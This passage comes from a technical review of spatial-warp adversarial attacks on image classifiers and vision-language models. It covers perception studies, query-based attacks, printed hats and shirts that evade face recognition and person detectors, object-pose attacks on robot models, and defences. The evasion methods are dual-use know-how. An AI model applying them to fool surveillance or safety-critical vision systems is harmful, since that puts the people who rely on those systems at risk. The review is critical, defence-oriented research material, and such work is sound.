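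| ReColorAdv colour change | 14%; 14.8% | 42%; 30.8% | 75%; 71.1% |

People called 4.1% of identical pairs different, and at the smallest limits they noticed changes only slightly more often than that. At the large limit, the warp and maximum-norm noise were almost equal in how often people noticed them and how often they fooled the classifier. At the medium limit, people noticed the warp more often than the maximum-norm noise, although the warp fooled the classifier less often. Euclidean noise did even better. At its small limit, it fooled the classifier more often than the medium warp did, and people noticed it half as often.

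These figures don't support the idea that warps are harder to see than noise of equal strength. The comparison of strength is rough, though, because each attack was tested on a different classifier, and an attack's success depends partly on how well that classifier's training worked. The paper reports about 1,000 answers per setting, but its total of 14,000 answers for 21 settings implies closer to 670. Even with 670 answers per setting, the gap between 11% and 17% is probably too large to be due to chance.

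The blank screen between the two pictures probably makes warps harder to notice, because without it the content would seem to jump when the second picture appeared. The results may therefore understate how visible a warped frame would be in a video, where no blank screen separates the frames.

### What the measures miss

Attackers can't ask a person to judge the image at every step of a search, so they use formulas to estimate how plausible it looks. Each formula has its own errors for warps.

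| Measure | What it computes | Warps it penalises too much | Warps it penalises too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel norm | Differences in value at the same position | Small shifts of sharp edges or fine texture | Bends in faint outlines |
| Displacement size | How far pixels move | Shifts of the whole picture, movement in flat areas | Short movements that bend a straight line |
| Smoothness penalty | Differences between neighbouring displacements | Rotations, uneven movement in flat areas | Shifts of the whole picture |
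| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure in small windows | Small shifts of fine texture | A bend confined to a few windows |
| LPIPS | Responses of a network's inner layers | Larger shifts of the whole picture | Changes to which the chosen network hardly responds |

Pixel norms are unreliable even for comparing one kind of noise with another. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each saw 40 pictures altered by four noise attacks, all with a limit of 16 grey levels, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two.

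SSIM can miss a visible warp because it averages scores over many small windows. If the windows are 11 pixels wide, a single vertical line in a picture 224 pixels wide falls in about 5% of them. Even if bending the line cut the score in those windows to 0.5, the average would still be above 0.97, though a viewer might see the bend at once.

LPIPS passes both pictures through an image classifier. At each position in a layer, it scales the responses of all channels so that together they have length 1. It then divides by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and strings all the layers together into one long list $\phi(x)$. The distance is

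$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 .$$

The original version also learns weights from human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues left these out. Each activation inside the network depends on a patch of the image, so a one-pixel shift usually changes activations less than it changes the pixels at an edge. But the measure compares activations at the same positions, so a large enough shift will make them differ.

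In Laidlaw's study, the average LPIPS distance of an attack, computed with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed it. Even distances from an untrained network correlated better than the Euclidean norm. But these correlations use averages over many pictures for each attack, so they are weak evidence about any single picture. People also noticed one attack in 9% of pairs and another in 27%, though both searched directly within an LPIPS limit of 0.5. The less visible attack may have stopped well short of the limit, or the other may have found changes that are more visible to people than their LPIPS distance suggests.

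Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, compared warps and noise using LPIPS and SSIM, without human participants. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds of perturbation. Larger values in the last two columns mean the image is further from the original.

| Limits on the attack | Accuracy | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 |
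|---|---|---|---|
| Warp up to 1.6 pixels, no noise | 24.30% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| Noise up to 8 grey levels, no warp | 36.09% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| Noise up to 8 grey levels, warp up to 0.4 pixels | 22.81% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| Noise up to 4 grey levels, warp up to 0.8 pixels | 28.20% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Noise up to 8 grey levels, warp up to 1.6 pixels | 9.74% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

The warp alone produces the pictures furthest from the originals on both measures. Adding a warp of up to 0.4 pixels to the noise lowers accuracy by 13 points and also brings the pictures slightly closer to the originals. This is possible because the attack doesn't have to use all the distortion it is allowed. Its loss doesn't reward further changes once the network misclassifies the picture, so a little movement at the edges can probably replace some of the noise.

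Jordan and colleagues also ran an attack that minimised LPIPS directly, with no other limit. It fooled the noise-trained network on every picture with or without a warp, but allowing a warp reduced the average LPIPS distance from 0.231 to 0.158, in the same units as the table. This is good evidence that the combination is efficient by LPIPS. It remains unclear whether people would also find the changes less noticeable, since the attack could be exploiting differences between LPIPS and human perception.

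Displacement and smoothness measures don't take into account what the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with six pictures warped at increasing values of $\tau$, GUAP's limit on uneven movement. In three of them, the distortion was almost invisible even at high values, but in the other three it became visible above 0.1. The warp was easier to notice in pictures with regular structure, because straight lines turned into curves.

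They made this observation themselves, without participants, and used it to choose $\tau = 0.1$ for their experiments. They also argue that the warp is useful in the physical world because few things in nature are straight. That is reasonable for a photograph of a bird, but streets are full of straight kerbs, poles and window frames, so a warp within the same limit would be easier to notice there.

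### Moving only the colours

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) makes a warp less visible by leaving brightness in place. The method converts the picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels, applies a displacement field to the colour channels only, and recombines all three. At the border between an orange shirt and a blue wall, a pixel keeps its brightness but takes on some of its neighbour's colour, much as in a slightly misaligned colour print.

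People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, which is why image compression can store colour less precisely. Because the attack warps only the colour, the outlines that viewers rely on stay in place, and the attack needs no smoothness penalty. One version also limits each displacement to less than a pixel in each direction by passing the raw values through the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1.

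The method has no effect on a grey image because its colour channels are the same everywhere. Before testing, Aydin and colleagues removed images with little colour: 1,467 of 10,000 from CIFAR-10 and 97 of 1,000 from an ImageNet-type dataset. The CIFAR-10 attacks in the table counted as successful if they produced any wrong label, while the others had to produce a chosen one.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 LPIPS | ImageNet-type success | ImageNet-type LPIPS |
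|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour warp, under one pixel | 88.8% | 0.006 | 86.8% | 0.008 |
| Colour warp, no limit | 98.1% | 0.009 | 96.1% | 0.009 |
| stAdv | 97.3% | 0.021 | 98.8% | 0.021 |
| C&W noise | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.013 |

The colour warp's images are much closer to the originals than stAdv's, but C&W noise matches the colour warp's best LPIPS score on CIFAR-10 and never fails. The noise has the stronger result there, because the averages cover only successful attacks and so exclude the 11% of images on which the limited colour warp failed, which were probably the difficult ones.

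Aydin and colleagues then showed people pairs of pictures with no time limit. The left picture was always an original, and the right was an identical copy, a colour-warped version or a stAdv version. Participants called the two the same in 87.01% of the identical pairs, 77.53% of the colour-warped pairs and 50.51% of the stAdv pairs. If we allow for the false alarms on identical pairs, people noticed the colour warp in about 11% of cases and stAdv's warp in about 42%.

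This test used only ten pictures, so the result depends heavily on which ten were chosen. The number of answers is also unclear. If 77 participants had each judged 30 pairs, there would be 2,310 answers, but the paper reports 1,860, which would match 62 participants finishing the test.

Converting every picture to grey would remove the colour warp, because the attack doesn't change the brightness channel. It would also lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on the other dataset. Compression might weaken the attack with less loss of accuracy, because it discards the fine colour detail that the attack changes.

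### Moving only the main object

*SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) keeps most of the picture unchanged. A separate network finds the region that stands out most, usually the main object, and the attack warps only the pixels inside it. The attack starts with a small region and enlarges it if the classifier still answers correctly after a set number of steps. It replaces the smoothness penalty with a limit on the displacements, which also changes during the search. *SRAW-Attack*, described earlier, instead allows more movement in the background.

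SSTA fooled five ImageNet classifiers, including two vision transformers, on at least 99.86% of pictures. Its average LPIPS distance was 0.0038, compared with 0.0135 for the colour warp and 0.1595 for stAdv, and its SSIM was 0.9987. Part of this advantage comes automatically from changing only a region of the picture. If the region covers a fifth of the picture, the mean squared error over the whole picture is a fifth of the error inside the region, however distorted the object looks.

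The value for stAdv is also more than seven times the 0.021 that Aydin and colleagues measured on a similar dataset. The victim networks and image sizes differ, but the size of the gap suggests that Liu and colleagues ran stAdv with much stronger warps than it needed.

Liu and colleagues asked more than 20 people to compare altered pictures with the originals, and let them zoom in for up to 100 seconds. The participants judged 88.98% of the SSTA pictures to be unmodified, but spotted more than 90% of the stAdv pictures and more than 30% of the colour-warped ones. Several altered versions could appear on the screen together, so an obviously distorted stAdv picture may have made a mild SSTA picture beside it seem untouched. Liu and colleagues also say that people could still identify the objects in the weaker methods' pictures, but they had asked participants only whether the pictures were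 the same.

### The same attack under different conditions

Since all four studies included stAdv, we can compare how people judged it.

| Study | Viewing conditions | Result for stAdv |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Side by side for 2 seconds | Chosen as more realistic in 47% of trials |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | One after the other, 1 second each | Called different in 8% to 37% of pairs |
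| Aydin and colleagues | Side by side, no time limit | Called distorted in 49% of pairs |
| Liu and colleagues | Up to 100 seconds, with zoom | Spotted in more than 90% of cases |

People noticed the warp more often when they could look for longer, but the studies also used different pictures and warp strengths, so the difference can't be attributed to viewing time alone. In the last two studies, stAdv was the baseline that a new method was meant to outperform, so the researchers had little reason to tune it for low visibility, whereas Xiao and colleagues had done so. The evidence therefore supports calling stAdv imperceptible only when the warp is gentle and people look briefly.

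In all four studies, people could also see the original, which a moderator normally lacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* includes a test closer to the moderator's task, though it too used noise rather than warps. Participants saw 50 single pictures, half of them altered, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They caught 42% of the altered pictures when the noise was limited to 16 grey levels and 27.4% when it was limited to 8, although at 8 they also mislabelled more of the clean ones. A similar test of warps would need both buildings and landscapes, because a curved door frame looks wrong even to someone who has never seen the original.

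## Attacks by queries alone, and deformations of physical surfaces

An attacker usually can't compute gradients for an online service, which returns labels and perhaps scores but keeps its weights private. This hardly matters for a warp with few parameters, because the attacker can try candidates, as Engstrom and colleagues did with rotations and shifts. A displacement field is much harder to search. A 32 by 32 picture has 2,048 displacement values, and measuring the slope of the loss for each one separately takes 2,049 queries per step, one for the current picture and one for each small change. A 224 by 224 picture takes 100,353 queries per step.

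### Estimating a gradient from random fields

It is cheaper to change all the displacements at once, at random. Let $\mu$ be the current field, $\sigma$ a small number, and $\epsilon$ a field of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. If $g$ is the unknown gradient, then to first order

$$L(\mu + \sigma\epsilon) \approx L(\mu) + \sigma\, g\cdot\epsilon .$$

Now multiply both sides by $\epsilon$ and average over many draws. The first term vanishes because $\epsilon$ averages to zero, and the second becomes $\sigma g$ because the components of $\epsilon$ are independent. With $n$ random fields $\epsilon_k$ and measured losses $L_k$, the attacker can therefore estimate

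$$g \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L_k\, \epsilon_k .$$

To lower the loss, an attacker moves the field towards the random fields that gave a low loss and away from those that gave a high one.

With few samples, the gradient estimate is very rough. If the loss is locally linear, ten random fields give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.07 on a 32 by 32 image and about 0.01 on a 224 by 224 image. Each step is therefore nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and the attack relies on the small components along the gradient adding up across steps.

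### STBA

Liu, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *STBA*, use this estimate to search for a displacement field. They warp only the fine detail of the picture:

1. Blur the picture with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter. The blurred version is the low-frequency part. The difference between it and the original, which holds edges and fine texture, is the high-frequency part.
2. Draw ten random fields around the current one, warp the high-frequency part with each, and add the low-frequency part back.
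3. Query the victim with the ten pictures. The loss is the lead of the correct label over its closest rival, plus five times the smoothness penalty from stAdv.
4. Subtract the mean of the ten losses, divide by their standard deviation, and use the results to estimate the gradient and update the field.
5. Clip the displacements to a limit that starts at 0.1 and grows during the search, and stop when the label changes.

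The split changes the effect of a displacement. Suppose the blur gives a pixel half the weight and its left and right neighbours a quarter each. At the earlier edge between brightness 10 and 200, the last dark pixel then has a low-frequency value of 57.5 and a high-frequency value of −47.5. Reading the high-frequency part a quarter of a pixel further towards the bright side raises the pixel by about 24 grey levels, half as much as warping the whole picture would. One pixel further into the dark area, the same displacement gives a brightness of about −2, which has to be clipped to zero. An ordinary bilinear warp could never produce such a value.

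STBA is thus only partly a geometric attack. It shifts the image's fine detail but leaves the blurred outlines in place, which amounts to adding noise made from the image's own edges.

The tests covered four undefended and four adversarially trained networks for each of four datasets. They compared STBA with six attacks that also use queries but add noise or patches. The table shows STBA alongside the best of these six in each case.

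| Network | STBA, 1,000 queries | Best rival, 1,000 | STBA, 10,000 queries | Best rival, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 99.64% | 96.89% | 100% | 99.97% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 95.87% | 96.78% | 100% | 99.84% |
| CIFAR-10, HYDRA (defended) | 67.30% | 36.24% | 98.24% | 58.60% |
| STL-10, Free AT (defended) | 61.58% | 79.04% | 97.34% | 91.24% |
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet-50 (defended) | 54.84% | 36.13% | 95.45% | 70.97% |

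On VGG-19, the attack needed an average of 142 queries for CIFAR-10 and 205 for ImageNet. Liu and colleagues say that STBA beats the rivals on every network, but their results include several exceptions, two of them in this table.

The figures for the competing attacks also look unreliable. With 1,000 queries, four of the six have success rates on STL-10 that match their ImageNet rates to two decimal places on at least three networks each, although the images and trained weights differ. Another oddity is that one attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network falls from 82.32% to 62.49% when its budget rises from 1,000 queries to 10,000, although it could have stopped after 1,000. I would trust STBA's own figures more than the comparison.

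STBA's lead on defended networks is partly due to the different limits on each attack. These networks had been trained on maximum-norm noise, and four of the rival attacks could only add that kind of noise, up to 0.05. STBA's warp had a separate limit, but the paper gives neither its unit nor its final value.

Liu and colleagues justify the split by comparing it with warping only the low-frequency part, which succeeded on 31.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures, against 99.4% for their method. This gap is expected, because brightness changes more gradually across a blurred picture, so displacements alter it less. To justify the split, they would need to compare it with warping the whole picture, which they did not do.

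A test with random fields would show how much the attack depends on its gradient estimate. With the published settings, each update changes a typical displacement by about 0.03, and almost all of that change is unrelated to the gradient. After the 14 or so updates that an average CIFAR-10 attack takes, the field may be mostly random jitter. The paper acknowledges that some pictures show jagged distortion and attributes it to the rough gradient estimate. If random jitter of the same size fooled the network nearly as often, the estimate would be contributing little to the attack.

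Liu and colleagues used their own ResNet-152 to make one adversarial picture, then uploaded it to the image recognition services of Google, Tencent and Baidu. Baidu's top label changed from "Building" to "Street", which had ranked fifth for the original picture. They present this as evidence that the attack applies to the physical world, but the picture was always a digital file. It is also a test of transfer, because they did not query the services while searching for the perturbation.

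### Simulated wrinkles

Few parameters make a query search easier, and they can also describe deformations that real surfaces undergo. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, attack vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, with a warp meant to resemble wrinkles in cloth or paper. They start from an imaginary height map $z(u,v)$, the sum of a large-, a medium- and a small-scale part. Each part consists of ripples around randomly placed centres:

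$$z_s(u,v) = \sum_{k=1}^{K_s} a_s\, \phi_s(r_k)\, e^{-\lambda_s r_k}.$$

Here $r_k$ is the distance from $(u,v)$ to the $k$-th centre, $a_s$ the height of the ripples, $\phi_s$ a wave made of sines and cosines, and $\lambda_s$ the rate at which the ripples die away. The large scale has two to four centres and the small scale six to eight. The slope of the height map then sets the displacement:

$$\Delta u = \gamma_u \frac{\partial z}{\partial u}, \qquad \Delta v = \gamma_v \frac{\partial z}{\partial v}.$$

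A displacement proportional to slope is closer to how rippled glass distorts the scene behind it than to how cloth wrinkles. On real cloth, the pattern looks narrower where the surface tilts away from the viewer, and folds hide part of it. The warp also covers the whole photograph, so at best it imitates a crumpled print of the scene rather than a crumpled object within it.

The attack also multiplies each pixel's brightness by $b + \beta \hat z$, where $\hat z$ is the height rescaled to between 0 and 1. The search keeps $b$ between 0.4 and 0.8 and $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.4, so the lowest points of the map lose 20% to 60% of their brightness. This is a large change, although the paper calls it mild.

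A genetic algorithm searches the parameters. It keeps eight candidate settings, scores the picture that each produces, and makes new candidates by mixing and randomly altering the best. If a candidate doesn't change the label, its score gives 70% weight to lowering the probability of the correct label and 30% to similarity with the original, measured by SSIM and LPIPS. Candidates that do change the label rank above all those that don't, in order of similarity. The search stops after at most 350 evaluations per picture.

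The table shows how accurately four versions of CLIP labelled 300 photographs from the COCO collection. The ITA attack changes only the lighting.

| Model | Unaltered | Lighting attack | Random wrinkles | Searched wrinkles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 64% | 68% | 58% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 84% | 75% | 66% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 51% | 53% | 42% |

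Random wrinkles cause most of the drop in accuracy, and the search adds a surprisingly small 9 to 11 points. If every picture had the same chance of failing under random wrinkles, eight tries would fool OpenCLIP on more than 99% of the pictures it normally gets right, yet up to 350 evaluations left it at 43% accuracy. Perhaps OpenCLIP still recognises some pictures under nearly all wrinkles. The search may also be losing good candidates, because it draws the ripple centres at random and doesn't refine them.

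We can't tell how much of the loss comes from the warp, because Hu and colleagues never tested it without the darkening. The lighting attack, which doesn't warp the image, is nearly as effective as the wrinkles found by search on three of the four models.

They then showed the pictures to models that write captions and answer questions, without running a new search. GPT-4 scored the captions out of 100 and marked the answers right or wrong.

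| Model | Captions, unaltered | Captions, random wrinkles | Captions, searched wrinkles | Correct answers, unaltered | Correct answers, searched wrinkles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 56.6 | 54.5 | 68% | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 64% | 40% |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 33.6 | 30.2 | 45% | 14% |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-L) | 75.1 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 63% | 32% |

The search targeted OpenAI's CLIP, and the paper lists the same image encoder for all four models, so this is an easy case of transfer. The models are also small and several years old. For captions, the search again adds only 1 to 4 points to the effect of random wrinkles.

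GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the pictures at 3.65 before the attack and between 2.29 and 2.72 after it. The study used no human raters. Hu and colleagues simulated all the wrinkles digitally and report no test on a printed, folded or worn surface.

### Real cloth and paper, with a printed pattern

Two older attacks did use real hats and shirts, and both contain a differentiable warp, but it has another job. In a geometric attack, the attacker chooses the warp parameters $\theta$. In these attacks, the attacker chooses the colours $\delta$ of a printed pattern, and random warps imitate what bending, movement and the camera will do to it:

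$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[ f\big(x \text{ with } T(\delta;\theta) \text{ pasted in}\big)\Big].$$

The function $f$ measures how well the victim model still recognises the person. The warp predicts distortion, and gradients pass back through it to the pattern. If the wearer replaced the pattern with plain white, the bends and folds would remain but the attack would fail.

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, attacked ArcFace, a public face recognition model, with a paper sticker on a hat. They bent the flat sticker image into a parabolic curve without changing its length, and tilted it to match the forehead. A spatial transformer then projected it onto a photograph of the face, and a second one brought the face into ArcFace's standard 112 by 112 pixel frame. They made small random changes to all these steps so that the pattern would not depend on one exact position. The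 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) classifies AdvHat as a sticker attack.

At one point, Komkov and Petiushko used gradients with respect to the spatial transformer's parameters to look for the best place for the sticker. The sticker always moved down towards the eyes, so they had people wear the hat as low as possible.

ArcFace gives two faces a similarity score of at most 1 and accepts a match above a threshold set by the operator. For most of the ten people tested, the printed sticker lowered the score by more than 0.5, and only one person still scored above 0.2. The thresholds the paper cites range from 0.328 to 0.823, so the system would have failed to recognise the other nine. In tests on four people, the stickers still worked when the head was tilted or the lighting changed, though less well. They also had less effect on other face recognition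 models. Komkov and Petiushko had full access to ArcFace and made a separate sticker for each person.

Cloth folds less predictably than a paper sticker. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) filmed people in a shirt printed with a checkerboard of 128 detectable corners. They fitted thin-plate splines to the corners' movement between frames to reproduce real folds. They then optimised a pattern to hide the wearer from a person detector under these spline deformations and other random changes, printed it on a shirt, and filmed people walking in it.

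| Share of frames in which the wearer escapes detection | Digital | Printed shirt |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, pattern made with splines | 74% | 57% |
| YOLOv2, pattern made without splines | 48% | 37% |
| Faster R-CNN, pattern made with splines | 61% | 47% |
| Faster R-CNN, pattern made without splines | 34% | 26% |

An accurate warp model therefore adds about 20 points on the printed shirt. This is the clearest physical evidence here that a differentiable warp is useful, but it does not show whether folds alone can fool a detector.

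The shirt worked best within 4 metres of the camera and 20 degrees of its axis. Beyond 7 metres, the camera couldn't resolve the pattern. Sitting down, which hides part of the shirt, cut success to 32%. Even in digital tests, a pattern made for one detector worked on the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. Fooling a detector in 57% of frames may not be enough to evade surveillance, because a surveillance system records many frames of each person and may need only a few detections.

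### Turning the object or the camera

An attacker who can turn an object can carry out a physical attack without a printed pattern. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, search for poses that cause errors in vision-language models. The pose has six parameters: three rotation angles, two shifts and a change of scale. A generative model reconstructs the main object in three dimensions from one photograph, and the attack then renders it in a new pose and blends it back into the background. A spatial transformer couldn't do this because it can't show the far side of an object.

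The search uses CMA-ES, a query method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then gradually moves and reshapes the distribution around the best ones. Describing the shape takes 21 numbers for six parameters, but about 2.1 million for the displacement field of a 32 by 32 picture, so STBA keeps the shape fixed.

Ruan and colleagues report that performance fell by 65% to 80% for recognition models such as OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, and by almost half for GPT-4o in captioning and question answering. They also say they reproduced such poses with real objects. The main doubt is whether the pose or the reconstruction causes the errors, since a generative model may draw the hidden side badly. Because the unrestricted search drifted towards distorted objects, they added a model trained on 120,000 rated pictures to penalise unnatural ones.

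Some of the same researchers applied CMA-ES to robots in *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025). They rotated objects in a simulator where a model used camera images and a written instruction to control a robot arm. OpenVLA, one of the models, failed on 23.5% of tasks with the objects in their usual poses, 56% with random rotations and 83% with rotations found by the search. The search allowed every orientation, including a cup on its side, so some failures may have occurred because the objects were harder to grip. This makes the result weaker evidence of a visual error, though the distinction matters little to someone who just wants the robot to fail.

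An attack that moves the camera may work without a search. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark in which camera changes cut the success rate of such robot models from over 90% to below 30%.

### What the attacker has to control

STBA and the wrinkle attack require control of the digital file and hundreds of queries that return scores. Someone uploading pictures to a service controls the file but may see only a label, and the service can easily spot a run of nearly identical uploads. AdvHat and the adversarial T-shirt require the model's weights to design the pattern, but after that the attacker needs only a printer. A pose attack requires access to the object or the camera, though the attacker can search for the pose beforehand on a similar model.

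Nobody could reproduce a finely tuned displacement field in a real scene by folding cloth, because the field moves thousands of positions by fractions of a pixel. Ordinary processing may also undo much of it in a digital file. If a service shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width, a displacement of half a pixel becomes an eighth of a pixel. STBA seems especially vulnerable, because it changes the fine detail that a slight blur removes. The STBA paper doesn't measure any of these effects, though the one picture it uploaded remained adversarial after whatever processing the three services apply.

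Large movements survive being photographed and resized much better than small ones, but a system that standardises position can cancel some of them. ArcFace's alignment step straightens and rescales the face before recognition, so tilting a photograph should have little effect, but distortion from bending the face within the picture would remain after alignment.

All the physical results above come from researchers' demonstrations, which can't show whether anyone has used such an attack outside research. An investigator could examine a printed pattern, but a model failure caused by deliberately tilting a cup or nudging a camera would look like an ordinary mistake.

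## Defences against warps, trained and proved

Adversarial training on noise can give a network some resistance to warps, but does not guarantee it. Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv against three versions of this defence. One trained on FGSM examples, another on PGD examples, and the third, ensemble adversarial training, used some examples generated on other networks. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, where all the noise was limited to 8 grey levels.

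| Network and training | FGSM | C&W | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, FGSM | 13.1% | 11.9% | 43.36% |
| ResNet-32, ensemble | 10.0% | 10.3% | 36.89% |
| ResNet-32, PGD | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| Wide ResNet-34, FGSM | 5.04% | 7.61% | 31.66% |
| Wide ResNet-34, ensemble | 4.65% | 8.43% | 29.56% |
| Wide ResNet-34, PGD | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

The meaning of these figures depends on which network the attacker used to make the examples. The paper says only that it generated examples against the two architectures and then tested the defences on them, which suggests that it used undefended networks. The noise results also suggest this. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of unaltered pictures and 54.2% under PGD computed on the network itself, with the same limit. Here, FGSM and C&W produced error rates of only 14% to 15% on the wide network,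 hardly higher than such a network's error rate without any attack.

So 49.19% is almost certainly a transfer rate. It shows that warps made without knowledge of the defence still fool a PGD-trained network about half the time, but an attacker with full access can do more damage. When Laidlaw and Feizi ran stAdv directly on a noise-trained network, accuracy fell to 16.0%.

The comparison with noise is also uneven, because stAdv had no limit on displacement, and larger changes may transfer better. In one ImageNet example from Xiao and colleagues, FGSM, C&W and stAdv each made an ordinary Inception-v3 classify a photograph of a cinema as a "missile". An adversarially trained Inception-v3 correctly classified the FGSM and C&W images as a cinema but still labelled the stAdv image "missile".

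### Blur, and an attacker who expects it

A defender can also process the picture before classifying it. Xiao and colleagues replaced each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it, which evens out small local changes. This restored accuracy on stAdv examples to 45.12% for ResNet-32, 50.12% for the wide ResNet-34, and between 59.00% and 79.71% for the three MNIST networks. They compare these results with about 70% for FGSM and about 80% for C&W, but they took the C&W figure from another study, so the gap may exaggerate how much harder warps are to undo.

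Part of the recovery probably happens because stAdv stops right where the label changes, so almost any further change to the picture can restore the original label. A blur also removes detail that the classifier needs, and this loss, rather than the warp, may cause some of the remaining errors.

Xiao and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defence. They added the averaging step to the network as an extra first layer and ran stAdv on the combined network. Because averaging is differentiable, the gradient passes through it to the displacement field, and the success rate returned to nearly 100%.

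### Training on the worst of ten warps

The obvious defence against rotations and shifts is data augmentation, which applies a random warp to every training picture. Engstrom and colleagues found that this works well on MNIST, moderately on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on ImageNet. Most random warps are easy for the network to handle, so it gets little training on the ones that would fool it.

They therefore adapted adversarial training. Searching the full grid for every training picture would make training hundreds of times slower, so they used the worst-of-10 attack instead and trained only on the warp with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes roughly six times as long.

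They also changed how the trained network classifies a picture. It labels several randomly warped copies, each rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the picture's size, and returns the most common label. Harmful warps often lie next to harmless ones, so a small random change to the attacker's warp often restores the correct label.

The table shows accuracy under the grid search over rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10%. The "wider" rows are for models trained with rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 13%.

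| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, voting | ImageNet | ImageNet, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.82% | 7.85% | 31.42% | 40.21% |
| Random warps | 58.90% | 69.65% | 32.90% | 44.46% |
| Random warps, wider | 61.69% | 76.54% | 33.86% | 46.98% |
| Worst of 10 | 69.17% | 77.33% | 52.76% | 56.45% |
| Worst of 10, wider | 71.15% | 81.52% | 50.23% | 56.23% |

Engstrom and colleagues summarise the ImageNet result as 56% for worst-of-10 training against 34% for augmentation, but only the 56% includes voting. When both methods use voting, the gap shrinks from 22 points to about 9, so voting, a simple change to the answering procedure, provides a good part of the improvement. When neither uses it, worst-of-10 training gains 19 points over augmentation.

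Worst-of-10 training also avoids the loss of accuracy that augmentation with random warps causes on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, the standard network scored 75.96%, the network trained on random warps 65.96% and the worst-of-10 network 76.14%. Augmentation even lowered accuracy under attacks that used only shifts, from 60.42% to 45.72%. The paper doesn't explain why training on random warps should do more harm than training on harder ones.

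Voting can lower accuracy if the network can't handle random warps. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92.62% to 80.37%, and on the standard MNIST network it reduced accuracy under attack from 26.02% to 18.80%. If the attacker turns a picture by 30 degrees, a random copy may end up turned by 45 degrees, which helps to explain why the CIFAR-10 networks trained on the wider range gained more from voting.

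The networks also adapted to the way the empty corners were filled during training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random warps with black filling kept 59.87% accuracy when the attacker also used black, but only 40.55% when the attacker used a mirror image. Training on both fillings gave 56.95% against black and 52.60% against the mirror image. Testing a defence only with the filling it was trained on can therefore overstate its accuracy by almost 20 points.

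### Training on displacements and noise together

Ten random draws are no use for a displacement field, which has thousands of free numbers. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, returned to gradients and trained networks on warps and noise at once. (They are not the group behind ADV².) Their objective nests an attack inside the training problem, as Mądry and colleagues did for noise:

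$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|d_p| \le 0.3,\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(\theta,\, T(x; d) + \delta,\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights. No pixel may move more than 0.3 pixels, about 1% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. This limit replaces stAdv's smoothness penalty, which needs a slower solver.

The attack updates the displacement of each pixel $p$ by

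$$d_p \leftarrow \Pi\left(d_p + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_{d_p} L}{|\nabla_{d_p} L|}\right).$$

The fraction keeps the direction of the pixel's gradient but sets its length to 1, so every pixel moves by the same distance $\alpha$. $\Pi$ then shortens any displacement that exceeds 0.3 pixels. If a pixel's gradient is (0.03, 0.04), its direction is (0.6, 0.8), and with $\alpha = 0.15$ the pixel moves by 0.09 horizontally and 0.12 vertically. Taking the sign of each gradient component, as FGSM does, would move every pixel diagonally.

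Each step of the joint attack makes two passes through the network:

1. Warp the original picture with the current field, add the current noise and use the gradient to update the field.
2. Warp the original again with the new field, add the same noise and use the new gradient to update the noise.

The second pass matters because the best noise depends on where the edges have moved. When Zhang and Wang trained a network with both updates computed from a single pass, its accuracy under the joint attack was 23.8%, compared with 53.1% for the two-pass version. During training, the attack targets a random wrong label, and the network learns from softened labels that give some probability to the other classes.

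The next table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracy of networks trained against multi-step attacks with that of networks trained against single-step attacks. All test attacks except FGSM took 20 steps.

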